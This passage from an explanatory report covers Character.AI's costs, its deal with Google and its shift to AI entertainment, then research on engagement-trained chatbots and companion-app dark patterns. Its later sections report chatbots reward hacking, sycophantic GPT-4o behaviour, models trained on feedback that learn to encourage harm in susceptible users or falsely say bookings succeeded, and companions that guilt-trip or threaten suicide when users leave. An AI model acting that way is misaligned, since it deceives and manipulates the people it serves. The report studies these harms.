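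A rough calculation shows how much caching mattered. It applies Shazeer's price to a model with 100 billion parameters and uses the hypothetical hour of chat from earlier, with 60 replies of 200 tokens and 8,000 tokens to read before each one. Writing the replies costs about a quarter of a cent. Reading costs nearly 10 cents without a cache, but only about half a cent if the software can reuse 95% of the text for free. For someone who chats 60 hours a month, caching reduces the total from about $5.90 to 43 cents. If 5% of users pay $9.99 a month, subscriptions bring in an average of 50 cents per user. The true costs would be higher, because real chips never reach their rated speed and storage isn't free. Caching therefore made the business possible at these prices, though still difficult.

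This work supports Shazeer's claim that the right product would force the company to solve problems that matter for general AI, since every developer of large models needs cheap inference. But according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, Character.AI adopted multi-query attention after finding that it did not significantly hurt engagement, whereas a laboratory aiming only at general intelligence would have worried more about its effect on reasoning.

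### The Google deal

On August 2, 2024, Character.AI announced that both founders were returning to Google. This was a license-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. Microsoft had made a similar deal with the startup Inflection a few months earlier. Google paid about $2.7 billion and received a non-exclusive license to Character.AI's language-model technology. *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reports that, under the terms, existing investors would be bought out at a company valuation of $2.5 billion, two and a half times the previous year's figure.

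Google was officially paying for technology, but Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that people widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the payment. ZenML reports that Google hired 32 researchers, including everyone on the pre-training team. Pre-training is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. The payment comes to about $84 million per researcher. Christopher Manning, who directs Stanford's AI laboratory, agreed that Shazeer was great in the field but asked whether he was 20 times as good as other people.

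Character.AI published a statement the same day, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The company described the founders' ambition in the past tense: "our goal of personalized superintelligence required a full stack approach". It wrote that many more pre-trained models had since become available. It would make greater use of other companies' models alongside its own and put more resources into new features and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The company also promised to keep "the flexibility to use our own or externally available LLMs", as quoted in CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*.

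Character.AI did not announce that it would stop training large models, and did not need to, because the people who knew how to build new ones now worked for Google. It could keep using the models it had.

Dominic Perella, Character.AI's general counsel, became interim chief executive and met with about 100 employees at a retreat in Napa, California, a few days later. Most of them had known him only as the company's lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) describes how they grilled him about the company's future.

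### Was it a merger?

Sisco reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its deal with Character.AI to avoid antitrust review. US law requires companies to notify the government of acquisitions above a certain size, but the deal left Character.AI formally independent. The inquiry was at an early stage, and officials had not accused Google of wrongdoing. Google replied that it had no ownership stake and that Character.AI remained a separate company.

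Whether the companies should have reported the deal is a separate question from whether it harmed competition, which the government can investigate even if nobody had to report anything. On both questions, Google can point out that its license was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could still sell the same technology to anyone else. But a startup that has lost all its pre-training staff can hardly compete in building large models, whatever rights it retains.

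How much competition the deal removed depends on what would have happened without it. The Decoder doubted that Character.AI could have stayed in the market for long, given its costs and rivals. It also cited a report that Elon Musk's xAI had considered buying the company, which Musk denied. If xAI was interested, the researchers might have strengthened a smaller competitor of Google instead.

Officials have since begun looking at deals of this type more broadly. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine them closely. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, warned that companies might hire talented people mainly to keep them from rivals. The Justice Department has also investigated Nvidia's license-and-hire deal with the chip designer Groq. The Next Web's *The Justice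 Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* explains that antitrust cases generally depend on whether control of a company has changed hands, and a non-exclusive license does not transfer control. A case against Google would face the same difficulty.

### "We are no longer doing that"

Character.AI changed how it described its purpose after the founders left. Its June 2024 post on inference presented the company's work as a way of bringing general AI into daily life. The sequel opened with "we're building personalized AI entertainment", as quoted by Colfax Research, which worked on it. Both posts describe closely related engineering for running large models cheaply.

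In June 2025 Character.AI appointed a permanent chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who had been advising its board. CNN (2025) reported that he had spent 15 years at Microsoft and six at Meta, where he was head of business products. Unlike Shazeer, who had talked about parameters and chips, Anand talked about television and social media. He hoped that people would create stories with Character.AI instead of consuming what he called "brain rot".

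That August, Anand told Wired that the company "gave up" on its founders' aspirations, according to Futurism. Asked about the mission of bringing personalized superintelligence to everyone on Earth, he answered, "We are no longer doing that." Character.AI had done a lot of work to move away from its own large language models and now relied more than ever on open-weight ones, such as Meta's Llama and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said dropping general AI had brought "clarity and focus" to the company's vision of AI entertainment.

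Anand later gave a shorter pitch in themediabrain's *Interview with Character.AI CEO Karan Anand*, describing Character.AI as a cross between Roblox (a games platform), TikTok (a video app) and Wattpad (a site for amateur fiction). By then, the company was trying to attract film studios and fans.

After switching to open models, Character.AI could still use its conversations to improve its characters, because anyone who has a model's weights can train it further. But a competitor could start from the same Llama model, and improvements to the characters no longer fed into a general model that the company had built. Futurism went a little too far in arguing that the switch undercut what had made Character.AI valuable to investors, on the grounds that the feedback loop was supposed to run from users into the company's own model.

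Character.AI also began to publish its training methods. Blockchain.News, summarizing a post on Character.AI's in-house Kaiju models, reported that a low-precision number format had made training up to 30% faster. In December 2025 the company described Squinch, Shazeer's method for compressing the data that chips exchange during training. *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining* (Kim, 2025) presents this as an account of early work, done before the company moved to open-source foundations. After that move, the company had little reason to keep the work secret.

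### Role-play or companionship

Anand also told Wired that Character.AI was primarily a role-play app, not a companion app, and he considered the two fundamentally different.

A reader can love a fictional detective without believing the detective loves them back. Similarly, someone who writes scenes with a chatbot may think of it as a toy or a co-author, and people who play many characters in many stories need not have a lasting attachment to any of them.

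Shazeer, however, had promoted the same product as a source of friends. In the interview with Wang, he called friendship a "cool first use case for AGI" and spoke of billions of lonely people. He said entertainment consists of "imaginary friends that don't know you exist". He looked forward to a character that knew a billion things about its user and complained that the current "lifelong friend" could remember only the last half hour. Shazeer treated entertainment and companionship as one market, but Anand needed to separate them at a time when parents were suing the company over harm to their children and lawmakers were writing rules for companion chatbots.

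The company's own usage figures do not settle the question. An average of 180 earlier messages behind each new one suggests that people stayed with a character for a long time. But this average counts messages, not users, so the longest conversations dominate it. In a chat of 1,000 messages, the average message has about 500 before it, while a chat that ends after ten messages adds very little. A long serial story would also produce the same figure as a long romance, and one conversation can be both if a user writes a love story with a character every night for a year. Calling that conversation role-play does not tell us how the user feels about it.

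### Why the goal changed

The decisive changes came ten months before Anand took over. His account suggests that the company chose a more sensible goal after reviewing its ambitions, but the timing makes this hard to believe as a full explanation.

A lack of money is a more likely explanation for Character.AI's move away from general AI. OODA Loop's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Google stepped in when the startup "began to flounder". Futurism adds that Character.AI had always struggled to earn revenue. Shazeer had known from the beginning that general AI would take enormous sums, but it may have been a surprise in 2024 that a product with millions of devoted users had not produced them. The company had raised less than $200 million in total. Google's payment was much larger, but the money that went to buying out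 shareholders was not available for training.

In August 2024 the company explained its decision by pointing to the supply of ready-made models. The timing fits well, since Meta had released Llama 3.1, its strongest open-weight model at that point, only ten days before the announcement. DeepSeek's best-known models appeared that winter, too late to influence the decision, but they made it easier to complete the change in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also have used Llama, yet they kept training their own models. Free models remove the need for a company to train its own if it wants to run a chat app, but not if it wants to be first to general AI.

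Character.AI's later tests show that its chat app had little need for the company's own models. Blockchain.News' *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* reports that with new models built on open-source ones, users spent 22% more time on the platform, started 13% more sessions and rated 60% more messages as positive. Retention among lighter users rose by 14%. The company then released one of the models, PipSqueak, to millions of people. Some of the gain may have come from better post-training and not from the open-source base. Either way, the result is awkward for the founders, who had expected the product to force them to build ever smarter models of their own. Users were happier with a well-adapted model that someone else had paid for.

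Users' demand for entertainment does not, by itself, explain well why Character.AI's goal changed in August 2024. Users were already talking to a Sherlock Holmes character in October 2022, and by September 2023 they averaged two hours a day, but the company kept training its own models throughout. Demand does explain what the company did after the change, because once the researchers had gone, it was left with a large audience that wanted stories.

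The founders' departure is the explanation that best fits the dates. In June 2024 the company was still talking about general AI. In August it lost its founders and its whole pre-training team on the day it announced that it was turning to other companies' models. Shazeer had given little sign of the change. In an interview that Fortune published on the day of the deal, he still promised that Character.AI would be the place where people came to do things they couldn't have imagined a year earlier.

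Money probably also explains the founders' departure. Google could offer them far more computing power than their own company could afford, and they would have had less reason to leave if subscriptions had paid for a billion-dollar model. Most likely, the chat business failed to finance the research, the researchers went where they could get financing, and open-weight models allowed the rest of the company to carry on without them. This differs somewhat from the claim that engagement drew Character.AI away from general AI, since the company had plenty of engagement but earned too little from it to pay for the next stage.

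### Where the founders went

The founders themselves kept pursuing general AI. Google made Shazeer a co-leader of Gemini, its main family of models, and licensed the technology that he and his colleagues had developed at Character.AI. One of the largest general AI programs in the world could therefore use some of what venture capitalists had funded as a character app.

Shazeer stayed at Google for less than two years. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company began (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) described the move as part of a contest for a small number of researchers at a time when many developers believed general AI was near. According to Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人*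 (2026), his new job was to lead research on model architecture, and OpenAI's Mark Chen praised his commitment to building AGI. Huxiu also blamed his departure on Google's slow internal reviews, a complaint much like the one he and De Freitas had made in 2021.

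## Training chatbots to keep people talking, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, a16z praised the "magical data feedback loop" at Character.AI. The same month, Chai Research, a smaller rival whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, explained how to build one. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) described how Chai used its users' behavior to score every reply, and measured how much longer people stayed as a result.

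### From behavior to a score

Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. The team first fine-tuned it on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary conversations had made it bland. The team then needed a reward model to distinguish engaging replies from dull ones.

AI developers commonly train reward models on the judgments of paid annotators, who rank tens of thousands of replies. Irvine and colleagues considered this slow and expensive, and they doubted that annotators could easily judge how engaging a reply was. They used three signals from the app instead:

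- **Continuation.** A reply gets the label 1 if the user goes on to send at least K more messages, and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, only the last reply in a conversation counts as a failure.
- **Retries.** A button lets users regenerate a reply they dislike. A regenerated reply gets 0 and every other reply gets 1.
- **Star ratings.** The app asks users to rate about 5% of replies, from one to four stars.

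In a blog post on the same work, Chai said its models sent 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20% of these and edited 3%. The retries gave Chai 14 million free labels a day. Chai took edits as a sign of real frustration, since people who edit a reply have typically retried it several times.

The reward model was a small version of GPT-2. It read the end of the conversation and a candidate reply, then estimated the probability that the reply would earn a 1. For each user message, the chatbot produced four candidates and the app sent the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N sampling, does not change the chatbot's parameters.

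Suppose a user tells a sea captain character about an awful day at work, and the model writes three candidate replies. The scores here are invented.

| Candidate reply | User continues | User does not retry | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Then rest, sailor. The tide turns tomorrow." | 0.70 | **0.90** | 0.64 |
| "Sit down and tell me who did it." | 0.88 | 0.85 | **0.76** |
| "Don't sleep yet. I knew your father." | **0.93** | 0.74 | 0.70 |

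A reward model trained on continuation would select the cliffhanger about the father, one trained on retries would select the reply that sends the user to bed, and one trained on both signals would select the reply that asks about the day. The chatbot is the same in all three cases, but after a few weeks the captain would behave noticeably differently depending on which reward model was used.

### Longer conversations and more return visits

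Chai tested its reward models on live users, always against the same chatbot without one. It reported conversations up to 70% longer and a gain of more than 30% in retention. The paper's abstract presents the second result as following from the first, but a month-long A/B test with separate groups of new users suggests a looser connection:

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
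|---|---:|---:|---:|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention. The model that predicted retries barely lengthened conversations but brought back about twice as many extra users. The margins of error on retention are about 4.5 percentage points, so the gap between the last two rows could be chance, but the gap between the first and last rows is less likely to be. All these gains are relative, so if 10% of users would have returned on day 30 anyway, a 30% gain means that 13% did.

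Adding training data lengthened conversations more than enlarging the reward model did. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, compared with 5 points for a tenfold increase in the reward model's size. An app with many users can therefore train a better reward model than a newcomer can, even if both start from the same open-weight chatbot.

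Choosing each reply from 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but Chai stayed with four. Each extra candidate takes computing time, and adding a one-second delay before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

Star ratings were the least useful signal. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. One trained to predict at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, so avoiding bad replies seems to matter more than finding brilliant ones.

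### Small models, then large ones

Chai's next paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), dealt with the cost of each reply. Its system chose one of three models, with 6 to 13 billion parameters each, at random to write each reply. Each model's input included the whole conversation, including the other models' replies, so its own replies took on some of their styles. Only one model ran at a time, so a blended reply cost no more than a reply from a single small model.

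The team gave the blend, each of its parts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to separate groups of users for 30 days. On day 20 the blend beat GPT-3.5 on retention and time spent, although GPT-3.5 had 175 billion parameters and needed about 21 times as much computation. Users engaged less with each small model on its own than with GPT-3.5.

This doesn't show that size is useless for chat, because Chai had fine-tuned its small models on conversations and used its reward model to choose their replies, while GPT-3.5 was a general model that Chai rented from OpenAI. Comparing the blend with the individual models in it is fairer, and variety clearly helped there. The practical lesson in 2024 for a company whose business is conversation was that it could raise engagement without paying for a more intelligent model.

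Chai later moved to larger models. Chai (2025) announced that it had trained a 32-billion-parameter model for social interaction, which it described as a step beyond blending. Like Character.AI, Chai eventually adapted a Chinese company's model. *AI Post Training*, on Chai's news page, describes reinforcement learning with ten times more computing power on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

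Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, so it can alter replies much more than best-of-four can. If a model writes a certain kind of reply once in a thousand attempts, that kind will appear among four candidates only about 0.4% of the time, however highly the reward model scores it. Repeated reinforcement learning can train the model to write such replies routinely.

Chai has published the algorithms it uses for this, but the reward they now maximize has to be partly inferred. In a 2025 press release, Chai credited training on "real human preference signals" with higher day-30 retention, and its news page describes a researcher's talk on its models as being about "optimizing for user retention". The reward is therefore very likely related to retention.

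### When the score rises and the chatbot gets worse

A reward model only estimates what users will do. If training optimizes for its score too heavily, the chatbot starts to produce replies that score well for the wrong reasons, which researchers call reward hacking. Meta has published two examples.

For Meta's character models on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie and colleagues trained the main reward model on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. They also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and used it to help select training examples. Meta tested eight versions after the July 2024 launch, and seven raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

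Version 12 was the exception, with engagement depth falling by 2.9% in the live test. On conversations from real users, the reward model had rated its replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high share. The new version used far more emojis, and the reward model's scores evidently overstated how much users liked them. Meta now treats a share above 65% as a warning.

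Nie and colleagues also report that version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, while the Llama model it came from had scored 68.0%. On one programming test the score dropped from 86.0% to 66.6%. Scores for general knowledge and easier arithmetic fell by only 3 to 4 points. Meta was not aiming for top scores on these tests, and fine-tuning on any kind of casual chat might have had a similar effect. Still, the drops are some evidence that work on an engaging chatbot does not automatically lead towards general AI.

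Meta's second example is its general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply. Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. The team then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much the heart prediction counted alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

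| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from live users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant became more cheerful, but its safety score fell somewhat, partly because users rarely gave refusals a heart reaction.

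Users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end conversations and said "bye" more often. In some conversations the most heavily trained version said goodbye in every message, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Training on Chai's continuation label would have penalized these replies. Training on user feedback can therefore make a chatbot try to prolong conversations or end them, depending on which feedback the company picks.

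### Learning whom to manipulate

Meta's failures were easy to spot and mostly harmless. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for worse ones. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it towards highly rated replies and away from poorly rated ones, then repeated the cycle with the new model.

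They built four settings. In one, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that supported them. In another, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error. The other two involved advice about risky actions and questions about politics.

Within a few rounds the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use, violence and theft. The booking assistant told users that their trip was booked when it wasn't, or tried to talk them out of going. The political chatbot agreed with extreme views.

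Real people in therapy would not all rate bad advice highly, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Most were independent-minded and rated harmful encouragement poorly. A minority, whose background descriptions implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated it well. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the trained model encouraged them to harm themselves or others and gave everyone else sensible advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, as long as something in the text distinguished the groups.

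Ratings from the other 98% only teach the model how to answer people like them, so they don't offset the minority's ratings. Once the model can distinguish the groups, it gets the most reward by treating them differently, and the majority's feedback doesn't penalize that.

On a companion app, a susceptible minority of users could supply a disproportionate share of the feedback, because labels like Chai's come from messages. If 2% of users are susceptible and each send ten times as many messages as other users, they would supply about 17% of the labels.

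Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies:

- **More safety training.** They mixed standard safety examples into each round, up to 75% of the data. The therapy chatbot remained harmful to susceptible users, but it scored better on safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that the problem was solved.
- **A judge.** Another language model read the conversations and removed harmful ones from the training data. This often reduced the harm, and no version of it worked reliably. In the booking setting the false confirmations stopped, but the assistant learned to steer people away from booking, which the judge often failed to notice.

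Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly missed the damage. The therapy chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no differently on these tests than it had before training.

These experiments used simulated users, in situations the researchers chose because they expected trouble. They show that a chatbot can learn through training to identify and exploit a small group of users who reward harmful replies, and that the usual checks may not detect this. They do not measure how many real users would reward such replies. The simulated conversations were only one or two exchanges long, while a companion chatbot has months to learn about someone. The same behavior appeared in Google's Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

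### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI had a similar but less targeted problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it strikingly sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the old version the next day.

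The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made things worse because people sometimes favor agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed.

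The release decision is better documented. Offline tests looked good and the users in the A/B test liked the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block future releases even when A/B tests look good.

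Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the account but thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. OpenAI had taken a different view in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A company still has to measure that satisfaction, and the easiest long-term measure is whether people come back.

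Neither statement mentions training on session length or return visits, and the evidence that OpenAI was pursuing them is indirect. The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. A company can track return rates without training a model to raise them, but *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* argues that if a company releases only the updates that improve retention, its models will drift towards retaining users, just as they would if retention were the reward.

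Choosing updates by A/B test can also push a chatbot toward keeping people talking, but much more weakly than training on user feedback. An A/B test produces one result for a whole update, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while Chai collected 14 million retry labels a day. Selection by A/B test could explain a gradual drift over many small changes, but a sudden change in a single update more likely came from the training rewards, as OpenAI said.

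### Warmth and its effects

Chatbots trained on approval tend to be warmer, as Meta's cheerful assistant suggests. *Position* (2026) argues that this training leads to sycophancy because the models fail to distinguish comforting people from endorsing their beliefs.

Receptiveness can be separated from sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) had a language model rewrite people's replies to personal dilemmas in a more receptive style, while keeping each reply's verdict on whether the person asking was in the wrong. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, yet standard measures rated the new versions as much more sycophantic. Some published findings of sycophancy may therefore reflect politeness instead.

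But training a model to be warm also seems to make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. These questions had correct answers, so politeness can't explain the difference.

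The best evidence on how a chatbot's warmth affects users comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), an experiment by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. They built five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity to make it more relationship-seeking or subtracted to make it more distant. The friendliest versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

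At first, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the relationship-seeking models and warmed to the distant ones. They never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful. A company that compared the models in a single session would have overestimated their lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold.

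Attachment, by contrast, increased. People who had talked to relationship-seeking models reported more sadness when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points over the month, and the difference grew during that time. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. After four weeks, their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to distant models.

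Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, and one can increase without the other, as in addiction. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their ratings changed over the month. Liking and wanting rose together for 45%, but 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less. The 23% is a share of all participants, including those with distant models. Relationship-seeking by the AI added roughly one such person for every 23 exposed to it, or one in 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

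Moderately friendly models had the strongest effects. The most intense version put people off, so a company that tested its chatbots carefully would settle near the level that produces the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level.

The participants had agreed to talk to the AI every weekday, so the study cannot show who would have kept coming back by choice. Sadness at ending conversations rose mainly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. The increase might reflect an ordinary dislike of endings as much as growing dependence.

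### Do people value what they return to?

Chai's case for its approach begins with Irvine and colleagues' assumption that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and return more often. Using an entertainment app is also voluntary, so someone who still opens it after a month has had plenty of chances to leave. Chai calls retention its "north star metric" and counts a user as retained if they send at least one message on day 30.

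Retention is a better target than conversation length or users' approval of a single reply. Flattery that users tire of within a week should not raise day-30 retention, and Chai's data support the idea that retention reflects quality to some extent. The reward model that lengthened conversations the most was the least successful at bringing users back. Avoiding replies that users rejected worked much better, and that seems unlikely to make anyone use an app compulsively.

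Retention still measures how much users want to use a chatbot, not how much they like using it, so like XiaoIce's six-month averages, it cannot distinguish valued use from compulsive use. Lu and colleagues conceded that retention may not match what is "of true interest", but they added time spent as a measure, which has the same weakness.

Chai already has the data to check for the pattern that Kirk and colleagues found. It knows which users return and collects hundreds of thousands of star ratings a day, so it could see whether the extra users a reward model retains rate its replies as highly in week four as in week one. The test would be insensitive because 84% of ratings are already at the maximum, but a steady decline in ratings among the most frequent users would be a bad sign.

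Letting users act on their regrets would provide better evidence. A company could randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without an engagement-trained reward model, and after a month offer everyone a daily limit that they could not lift until the next day. The two groups should ask for limits about equally often if the training produced conversations that people value, but the group that used the app more should ask more often if the training produced compulsion. Researchers could then pay a random half of the heavy users to stop for a few weeks, measure their sleep, mood and time with friends, and count how many returned after the payments ended.

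## Product features that hold users and sell upgrades, 2023 to 2026

Companion apps also hold users through the features around the model. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, following a script through each app from sign-up to canceling a subscription. They counted 276 dark patterns, meaning designs that steer or mislead users to benefit the company against the users' interests. The total includes both minor cases, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X, and serious ones, so the individual features are more informative.

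### Limits that a subscription lifts

Limits on free messages or memory sell subscriptions best when users already want what is being withheld. Paradot tells users that their companion has formed memories of them, then shows an upgrade offer to anyone who taps to read those memories. Nomi and HiWaifu display some subscriber-only features as if they were available to everyone. Rauh and colleagues found that all five apps they studied sometimes hid the fact that a feature required payment until the user had started using it.

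A chatbot's behavior can also push users into the daily message limit. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. One woman's boyfriend on the app BIMOBIMO would block her during arguments, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, "and then you have to pay for more". Chen and Hiniker call designs like this "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to look after a relationship. One user's story isn't enough to show that the company planned the arguments, since sulking lovers are common in romantic fiction and any long scene can use up the free messages and lead to a sale.

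### Currency, cards and gifts

Virtual goods let the most devoted users spend more than the price of a subscription. All five apps have their own currency, which makes it harder to see how much real money an item costs and often leaves users with a small balance to come back and spend. Replika users can buy things for their companion, and the avatar acts pleased when they do. Linky sells random draws of collectible cards of varying rarity, a practice Rauh and colleagues classify as gambling. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for others.

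Replika, Linky and Paradot also give users currency for opening the app each day. This is a cheap way to raise retention, since someone who only collects coins uses almost no computing but may still count as active. Linky puts the reward on its subscription screen, so users who collect it see the subscription offer again.

The same three apps assign levels to the user's relationship with a character. Users earn higher levels, which unlock features such as greater "intimacy" with the character. xAI's companions have a similar affection score. Levels give people a reason to keep chatting and something to lose if they switch to a rival.

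### Notifications, ads and feeds

Unprompted notifications bring people back to see more ads or offers, and may remind subscribers why they are paying. Linky sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and it was not always clear whether they came from a character or another user. Turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also give users currency for turning notifications on.

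Some notifications continue the story of the user's relationship with the companion. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants visited her human boyfriend's city, her Character.AI companion sent messages such as "why are you with a person and not me right now?" Another participant, who used ByteDance's Maoxiang, suspected that her companion's unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but still thought the companion might need companionship more than she did. Meta's chatbots have also sent unprompted messages.

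HiWaifu opens each chat with an ad that users cannot skip. When they close the chat, a pop-up suggests similar characters, and the next chat brings another ad. Mobile games often make ads optional and give players in-game currency for watching them, which earns money from people who would never buy anything.

Social features supply material that the company does not have to write. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot let users publish characters, display how popular each one is and pay creators in currency. Linky also ranks its users on leaderboards. Character.AI has also moved towards shared content. In late 2025, when it announced an end to open-ended chat for Americans under 18, it planned to direct them to videos, stories and streams featuring its characters. Each private reply is generated for one person, but thousands can watch the same video and may see ads with it. A feed can therefore make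 money from engagement at a much lower computing cost than chat.

### Deleting the account

In November 2025, a screenshot of Character.AI's account-deletion screen spread on X. The screen read "You'll lose everything" and listed "the love that we shared" among the losses. The post drew more than 3.6 million views in 48 hours, according to *User Revolt Erupts on X as Character AI Quit Posts Go Viral*, an article from the news site Decrypt. Users called the message exploitative, and some compared leaving the app to overcoming an addiction.

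The appeal to love adds nothing to the necessary warning that deletion will erase a user's chats. It protects the income an account might still bring in from renewals, ads or a later return. It also backfired, since several users said the screenshot had prompted them to delete their accounts. Character.AI told Decrypt that it valued its community and would keep testing its safety systems, but did not address the wording.

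Companions can also protest when users say they are leaving. Rauh and colleagues told each chatbot that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's chatbot begged them not to go, while Linky's and Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's reply included some mild guilt-tripping but ended with the character walking away. Paradot's sent only a picture of the companion with a blank expression.

When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants tried to break up with her Character.AI companion, it threatened suicide, which left her afraid to try an AI relationship again. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill figure from a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than an attempt to retain her. Companies can screen out such threats whatever their origin.

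### How companions respond to goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not Character.AI's co-founder Daniel De Freitas), Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied these reactions systematically. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest chats. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), that a goodbye gives the app "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave". A company that earns money from engagement may be tempted to use that signal.

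The researchers then audited PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and saved the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, 1,200 in all, and two of the researchers classified them by hand.

"Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions" found manipulative replies to 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%, and a sixth app, Flourish, had none.

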